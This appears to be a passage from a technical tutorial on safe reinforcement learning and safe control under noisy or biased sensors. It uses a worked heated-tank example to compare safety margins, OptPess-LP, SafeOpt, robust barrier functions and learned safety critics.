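| 10,000 | 0.06 °C | 1 °C | 78.9 °C |

Taking more readings shrinks the margin for noise towards zero but leaves the margin for bias at 1 °C. If biases in either direction are equally likely, an average reading of 78.4 °C gives a true reward of about 1.84 per step, compared with almost 2 just below the limit.

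If the liquid's temperature also fluctuates, the designers need a larger margin, because the next step may be hotter than the average. Take a fluctuation with a standard deviation of 1 °C, which the designers have already separated from the sensor noise. The variance of a single reading is then $1 + 4 = 5$, and the margin becomes

$$1 + 3.09\sqrt{1 + \frac{5}{n}}.$$

With 100 readings, the margin is 4.17 °C, so the average reading must stay below 75.8 °C. Unlimited readings would reduce the margin only to 4.09 °C.

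If the thermometer reads a full degree low, this margin also allows a breach in about one step in a thousand. To keep the chance of any breach in a thousand steps below 0.1%, the designers could limit the chance of a breach at each step to one in a million. The multiplier then rises from 3.09 to 4.75, and the highest safe average reading falls to 74.1 °C.

Farokhi, Leong and colleagues derive similar margins for systems with known dynamics and random disturbances of unknown size in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments* (2021). The margins shrink as the controller observes more disturbances, but only to a minimum set by the real fluctuation. For one temperature, 100 observations and 99.9% confidence, their first formula gives a margin of about 32 standard deviations, and a second, based on a sharper inequality, gives 6.9. In the fluctuating tank, the margins would be about 32 °C and 6.9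 °C, although 3.09 °C is enough for normally distributed fluctuations of known size. The liquid behaves identically in all three cases, so the large difference comes from the inequalities in the proofs.

Some designers choose a safety margin by hand. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot path planner that can keep further from obstacles than the task requires, to allow for perception noise and errors in following the planned path.

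### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

The tank's controller needs to check only one temperature, but an agent in a constrained MDP must keep a total cost within a budget while it is still learning the costs, the rewards and the dynamics. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for this problem, OptPess-LP, which runs for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The designers must supply a *safe baseline policy* whose expected total cost $c_0$ is known and below the budget $B$.

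In each episode the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates the average reward $\hat r$, the average cost $\hat c$ and the transition probabilities from all earlier episodes.
2. It computes an error allowance $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$ for each state and action at each step of the episode. $N$ is the number of earlier visits and $Z$ is a factor that grows slowly with the required confidence and the size of the problem.
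3. It replaces the estimated cost with the pessimistic value $\hat c + (1 + H|S|)\,\beta$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.
4. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward, also proportional to $\beta$, so that poorly explored actions look attractive.
5. If the baseline policy's pessimistic cost is at least halfway from $c_0$ to $B$, it runs the baseline policy. Otherwise it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, and uses linear programming to find the one with the highest optimistic reward.

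Pessimism about cost keeps the agent safe but on its own would give it little reason to try anything new, so the agent is also optimistic about reward. In the factor $1 + H|S|$, the 1 allows for noise in the cost readings and $H|S|$ allows for errors in the estimated dynamics. The $H|S|$ term is far larger because a wrong transition can affect the cost of every later step.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with any chosen probability below 1, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. The regret, added up over all episodes, grows in proportion to

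$$\frac{H^3}{B - c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3\,|A|\,K},$$

ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$. The average loss per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. A baseline policy that nearly uses up the budget makes learning much slower, because the agent has little room for pessimistic costs.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, describe a similar algorithm, DOPE+, that also needs a safe baseline and keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget. They use separate allowances for cost noise and dynamics error, and reduce the second. An earlier algorithm, DOPE, assumed that a wrong transition could change the later total by as much as $H$ every time. Such large changes can't happen at every step of an episode, so Yu and colleagues bound the variance of the later totals instead. Their regret grows in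 proportion to

$$\frac{H^{2.5}}{B - c_0}\sqrt{|S|^2\,|A|\,K}.$$

This is an improvement for very long training runs. The proof helps little with shorter ones because its allowance for dynamics error includes a term that has a constant of $10{,}000\,H^2|S|^2$ and shrinks only as visits accumulate.

Both papers assume that the noise in the rewards and costs has a mean of zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, so neither guarantee covers bias. In the previous section, a sensor that read each step's cost 0.01 too low let the agent exceed its budget by 1. These algorithms would eventually allow the same excess in every 100-step episode, because the allowance $\beta$ shrinks towards zero as visits accumulate.

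If the designers know a limit on the bias, they can lower the budget by the largest total error, which is 1 in this example. But the baseline policy must also be safe under the lower budget. If the budget were 5 and the baseline cost 4.5, the correction would lower the budget to 4, and the baseline would exceed it.

The assumption that the error in the cost has zero mean also fails when the controller computes the cost by comparing a noisy temperature with a threshold, as explained in the previous section.

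Designers who know of no safe policy can't expect to avoid every breach. For them, Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires knowing only that some policy has a cost of $c_0$. It trains on a weighted difference between reward and cost, and tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks over time. The total excess cost then stays below a fixed bound however long training continues. Episodes under the budget offset episodes over it in this total, so it can be small even if some episodes were quite unsafe. Yu and colleagues criticise measures of this kind and count only the episodes over budget.

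### Exploring outwards from safe settings

The tank's designers can calculate a margin from 100 readings at a heater setting, but they must run the heater at that setting to take the readings. They therefore need a way to judge a new setting before trying it.

*SafeOpt*, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, extends what is known about safe settings to their neighbours. In its original form it maximises an unknown function $f(x)$, such as a patient's comfort at treatment setting $x$, without ever trying a setting where $f(x)$ is below a threshold $h$. Later versions allow separate functions for the objective and for safety, which the tank would need. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the steps:

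1. Start with some settings that are known to be safe.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process* to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every setting, including untried ones. The algorithm uses the interval $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$ as its range for $f(x)$.
3. Add a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if, for some safe setting $x$, the lower end of the range minus $L$ times the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at least $h$. Here $L$ is a known limit on how steeply $f$ can change, called a *Lipschitz constant*.
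4. Among the safe settings, list those that might be the best and those that might reveal new safe settings.
5. Measure $f$ at the listed setting with the widest range, and repeat.

For the tank, the designers can do the third step without a Gaussian process. Each extra kilowatt adds at most 2.2 °C, so the Lipschitz constant is 2.2. They can safely start at 27 kW, where the liquid can't be hotter than 79.4 °C. Suppose the gain is really 2 and 100 readings average 74 °C. With 1.6 °C allowed for noise and bias, the liquid is at most 75.6 °C, so they can add nearly 2 kW. At 29 kW the readings average 78 °C and the liquid is at most 79.6 °C, so they can add only about 0.2 kW more. The steps keep shrinking as the average reading approaches 78.4 °C, the same limit as before.

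SafeOpt's guarantee is that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting and it converges to the best setting it can safely reach. The guarantee depends on the multiplier $\beta$. A common choice at step $t$ is

$$\beta_t = \lVert f \rVert + R\sqrt{2\big(I_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $R$ is an upper bound on the size of the noise, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $I_{t-1}$ is an upper bound on how much the earlier measurements could have revealed about $f$. The *norm* $\lVert f \rVert$ measures how large and irregular $f$ is under the Gaussian process used. Again, the noise must average to zero, so a constant sensor bias needs a separate allowance.

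In practice, researchers have found this multiplier too large to use. Fiedler and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every implementation replaces it with a convenient value such as 2, 3 or 4. To test this, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With $\beta = 2$, the true function went outside the range meant to contain it, at one or more points, in an average of 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so this value worked well for some functions and very badly for others. The failures are unsurprising, because a norm of 10 is enough to make the justified multiplier greater than 10.

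They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs (29%). That rate is specific to this function, but the result shows that the shortcut can break the guarantee even when the noise behaves exactly as assumed.

The correct formula requires an upper limit on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive one from what they usually know about a system. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a limit makes the algorithm over-cautious, while too low a limit can make it unsafe. A Lipschitz constant is easier to justify because it has a physical meaning, like the 2.2 °C per kilowatt. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose a version whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. They report that it performed better than existing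 methods on several classes of function.

Another response is to estimate the norm from the data. *PACSBO* does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the measurements used to estimate a Lipschitz constant must already be safe, and the same concern seems to apply to the norm. If a function is smooth over the settings tried so far but changes sharply just beyond them, safe measurements will not reveal the change without some further assumption.

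### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

SafeOpt chooses settings and then waits for a result. A robot or a vehicle needs a safety check that runs continuously while it moves. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ provides one. It is positive when the state $x$ is inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

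where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The system may therefore approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it can't move outwards.

Consider a version of the tank that heats gradually. Each minute it loses 5% of its excess over 20 °C, and each kilowatt adds 0.1 °C, so 30 kW holds it at 80 °C. Let $h = 80 - T$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$. The liquid may then warm by at most 1 °C a minute at 70 °C, and by at most 0.1 °C a minute at 79 °C. In terms of the heater power $u$, the condition is

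$$0.1\,u \le 0.05\,(T - 20) + 0.1\,(80 - T).$$

Suppose the liquid is at 80 °C and the thermometer reads 79 °C. The right-hand side comes to 3.05, so the controller allows 30.5 kW and the liquid keeps warming. If the controller always uses the highest power allowed, the liquid settles at 80.5 °C.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term for this error. Write the rate of change of $h$ as $p(x) + q(x)\,u$, where $p$ is the rate without any control and $q$ is the effect of each unit of control. If $\hat x$ is the measured state and its error is at most $\epsilon$, the new condition is

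$$p(\hat x) + q(\hat x)\,u - \epsilon\,\big(L_p + L_\alpha + L_q\,|u|\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(\hat x)\big).$$

The constants $L_p$, $L_\alpha$ and $L_q$ limit how steeply $p$, $\alpha(h)$ and $q$ change with the state. The last part of the added term grows with $u$, so stronger actions need a larger margin when their effect depends on a poorly measured state.

In the tank, $L_p = 0.05$, $L_\alpha = 0.1$ and $L_q = 0$. With an error of at most 1 °C, the controller subtracts 0.15 from its calculation. At a reading of 79 °C it now allows only 29 kW, so liquid that is actually at 80 °C starts to cool. If the thermometer always reads 1 °C low, the liquid settles at 79 °C.

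This margin is larger than necessary. If the liquid is hotter than its reading, it is closer to the limit, but it also loses heat faster, and the two effects partly cancel. The general formula adds their sizes instead. Subtracting 0.05 would have been enough to keep the liquid from passing 80 °C.

Dean and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe region if it starts inside, the measurement error never exceeds $\epsilon$, the dynamics are known, and the controller always has an action that meets the condition. The guarantee covers any error within the limit, including a constant bias, but not normally distributed noise, which has no maximum and will eventually exceed any $\epsilon$. In practice, the controller can also reach a state where no action meets the condition. Designers often let it relax the condition slightly in that case, and the guarantee then no longer strictly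 holds.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must not tip too far. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary barrier controller let the vehicle leave the safe region, while the robust one kept it inside. In a second test, the vehicle's position and tilt were estimated from camera images by a model trained on 800 images with noisy labels. Again, only the robust controller kept the vehicle safe.

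The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run. The test shows how hard it is to find a reliable $\epsilon$ for a learned sensor. The camera system would also learn any bias in the instrument that supplies its labels.

### When the limit itself is uncertain

The methods so far assume that the designers know the limit and are unsure only how close the system is to it. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider an agent that must also learn the limit, such as a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads or a doctor setting doses of a new drug. In their algorithm, SPOT, the agent receives a noisy reading of the limit at each step, along with the reward and the safety signal.

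SPOT averages the readings of the limit over a recent window of episodes. The window grows as training continues, so the average becomes more precise even though old readings eventually drop out. The pessimistic version tightens the estimated limit by an error allowance that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of relevant readings in the window. An optimistic version loosens it by the same amount to encourage exploration.

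Zuo and He prove that both the regret and the total safety violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. The average violation per episode therefore falls towards zero, but the total can keep rising. This guarantee is weaker than that of OptPess-LP, which permits no episode over budget. Zuo and He's guarantee also covers only zero-mean errors. If every reading of the limit is too lenient by the same amount, the agent learns a limit that is too lenient.

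### Limiting individual outcomes

The previous section introduced Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule for keeping each treatment's observed toxicity below a threshold with a chosen probability. The rule uses the patient's average toxicity, which their algorithm must learn.

The algorithm fits a linear model that predicts toxicity from the patient's measurements. For each new patient, it considers all the models that fit the earlier data well enough and uses the one that predicts the highest toxicity. It then adds an allowance for random variation and finds the largest dose that keeps the total within the threshold. To estimate the treatment's benefit, it uses the most optimistic model instead. The algorithm needs no safe baseline policy, because a dose of zero is always safe and known limits on the model show that some small doses are safe too.

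As with the margin in the fluctuating tank, the allowance for not knowing the average shrinks as the algorithm treats more patients, but the allowance for random variation remains.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds with five random seeds, the observed cost exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds. An algorithm that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the threshold. The comparison shows how different the two requirements are, but it doesn't show that the second algorithm failed, since it wasn't designed to limit individual outcomes. The simulated noise had a mean of zero, as the proof assumes. A test that always under-reports toxicity would break this assumption and pass unsafe doses as safe.

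Stricter protection reduces the benefit. In the earlier dosing example, with an average toxicity of 1 and a threshold of 0.8, limiting only the expected toxicity allows 80% of a full dose. Limiting individual outcomes with 95% confidence allows 64%. The benefit in that example is proportional to the dose, so the patient loses a fifth of the benefit. Part of this loss comes from not knowing the shape of the noise. If the designers knew the noise was normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they could allow 69%.

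### Putting caution where the cost estimate is uncertain

The methods above come with proofs but mostly suit small or well-understood problems. For larger problems, researchers usually rely on learned safety critics. Bethell and colleagues propose an *uncertain safety critic* as an alternative to the uniformly cautious critic described earlier. It concentrates its pessimism in particular places.

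For each recorded state and action, the training method estimates how strongly that sample influences the critic's parameters. A large influence suggests that the critic was trained on little similar data. The method raises the predicted cost more where the influence is high, and doubles the weight of this increase if the predicted cost is also above average. A refinement step then moves the most uncertain estimates towards those for similar cases with less uncertainty.

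The table gives the average reward and cost per episode, in that order. The figure after each task's name is presumably its cost budget.

| Task | Ordinary safety critic | Critic cautious everywhere | Uncertain safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
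| CarButton2 (5.0) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The uncertain critic earned the highest reward of the three on four tasks, but its average cost also exceeded the listed figure on four tasks. In *CarButton2*, it tripled the ordinary critic's reward and raised the cost from 4.04 to 6.32. If 5.0 is the limit, only the ordinary critic met it.

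Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations. This figure matches the comparison with an agent that has no safety critic, which had a cost of 9.50 in *CarButton1*. The ordinary critic had almost the same cost on that task as the new method.

The method has no formal safety guarantee, and the paper reports no tests with added sensor noise. It addresses the critic's uncertainty about unfamiliar situations, so it does little about a constant sensor bias, as with the discount for uncertain rewards described earlier.

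### Which errors each method covers

| Method | Zero-mean sensor noise | Sensor bias | Dynamics error | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank margin | Yes | Yes, up to 1 °C | Not needed once the tank has settled at a measured setting | Liquid below 80 °C with 99.9% confidence | Known noise and a limit on bias |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE+ | Yes | No | Yes | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | A safe baseline policy |
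| SafeOpt | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the unknown function | No unsafe setting tried, with high probability | Safe starting settings, a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the norm |
| Robust barrier function | Only if bounded | Yes, up to $\epsilon$ | No | The system never leaves the safe region | Known dynamics and an available safe action |
| SPOT | Yes | No | Yes | Average violation falls towards zero | Unbiased readings of the limit |
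| Individual-outcome limit | Yes | No | Not applicable, since each decision is separate | Each observed cost below the threshold with a chosen probability | A correct type of cost model and a limit on noise |
| Uncertain safety critic | Not tested | No | Indirectly, through uncertain cost estimates | None | Enough varied data |

Most of the proofs cover zero-mean noise, which more data would reduce anyway. Only the tank margin and the robust barrier function cover bias, and both rely on the designers to say how large the bias could be. Designers can add a similar allowance to the other methods, as in the lower-budget example, but they can't work out how large to make it from the biased sensor's data.

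Unlike all of these methods, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* accounts for uncertainty only in the dynamics. It draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a tightened budget in every one. Like ActSafe, described earlier, it assumes that states are measured accurately and the cost function is known, so it doesn't guard against sensor error.

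### The objection that these methods are too cautious

Safety margins can make a system too cautious to be useful. Fiedler and colleagues say that the standard error bounds can stop SafeOpt from exploring at all. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar criticism of earlier methods that tighten the cost limit to allow for uncertain dynamics.

The formulas of OptPess-LP can require a long wait before the algorithm may try anything other than its baseline policy. With ten states, four actions, episodes of ten steps, a budget 2 above the baseline's cost, and 99% confidence over 100 million episodes, the wait is at least about 35 million episodes. That figure assumes the baseline always follows the same path, so that every episode adds data about the same states. Nearly all of the wait comes from the allowance for dynamics error. The allowance for cost noise alone would require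 about 3,400 episodes.

Researchers often use a smaller margin than the proof requires. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for how many versions of the dynamics its guarantee needs, which comes to at least 300 million for a system with four state variables, a norm limit of 3 and 99% confidence. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice. That may well be true, but the evidence for safety then comes from the experiments rather than the theorem. SafeOpt's multiplier of 2 also worked in several published applications before Fiedler and colleagues found functions on which it failed.

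The right amount of caution depends on what a breach would destroy. Suppose a breach wrecks the tank at once and ends all further reward, and the sensor's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 °C. The designers adjust the heater until the average of 100 readings equals a chosen target, and then leave it alone. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the results are as follows.

| Target for the average reading | Chance of wrecking the tank | Expected total reward |
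|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 50% | 97 |
| 79 °C | 4% | 182 |
| 78.4 °C | 0.003% | 184 |

The full margin lowers reward by about 0.16 per step but still gives the highest total of the three. A target of 78.6 °C would give a slightly higher total, about 186, so the 99.9% rule is a little too cautious here. If a breach only spoiled one batch of liquid, a much smaller margin would be best. Similarly, Fiedler and colleagues note that when a robot's crash only ends a trial, faster learning can justify a few crashes, and they recommend methods designed for that case over SafeOpt.

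The calculation also assumes that being too cool reduces the reward only slightly. For a patient who needs insulin, giving too little to avoid an overdose can also cause harm, so the designers must set limits on both sides.

Better measurement often lets designers reduce the margin without accepting more risk. If the technician in the earlier example measured the bias to within 0.1 °C, the corrected average reading could rise from 78.4 to 79.3 °C with the same 99.9% confidence.
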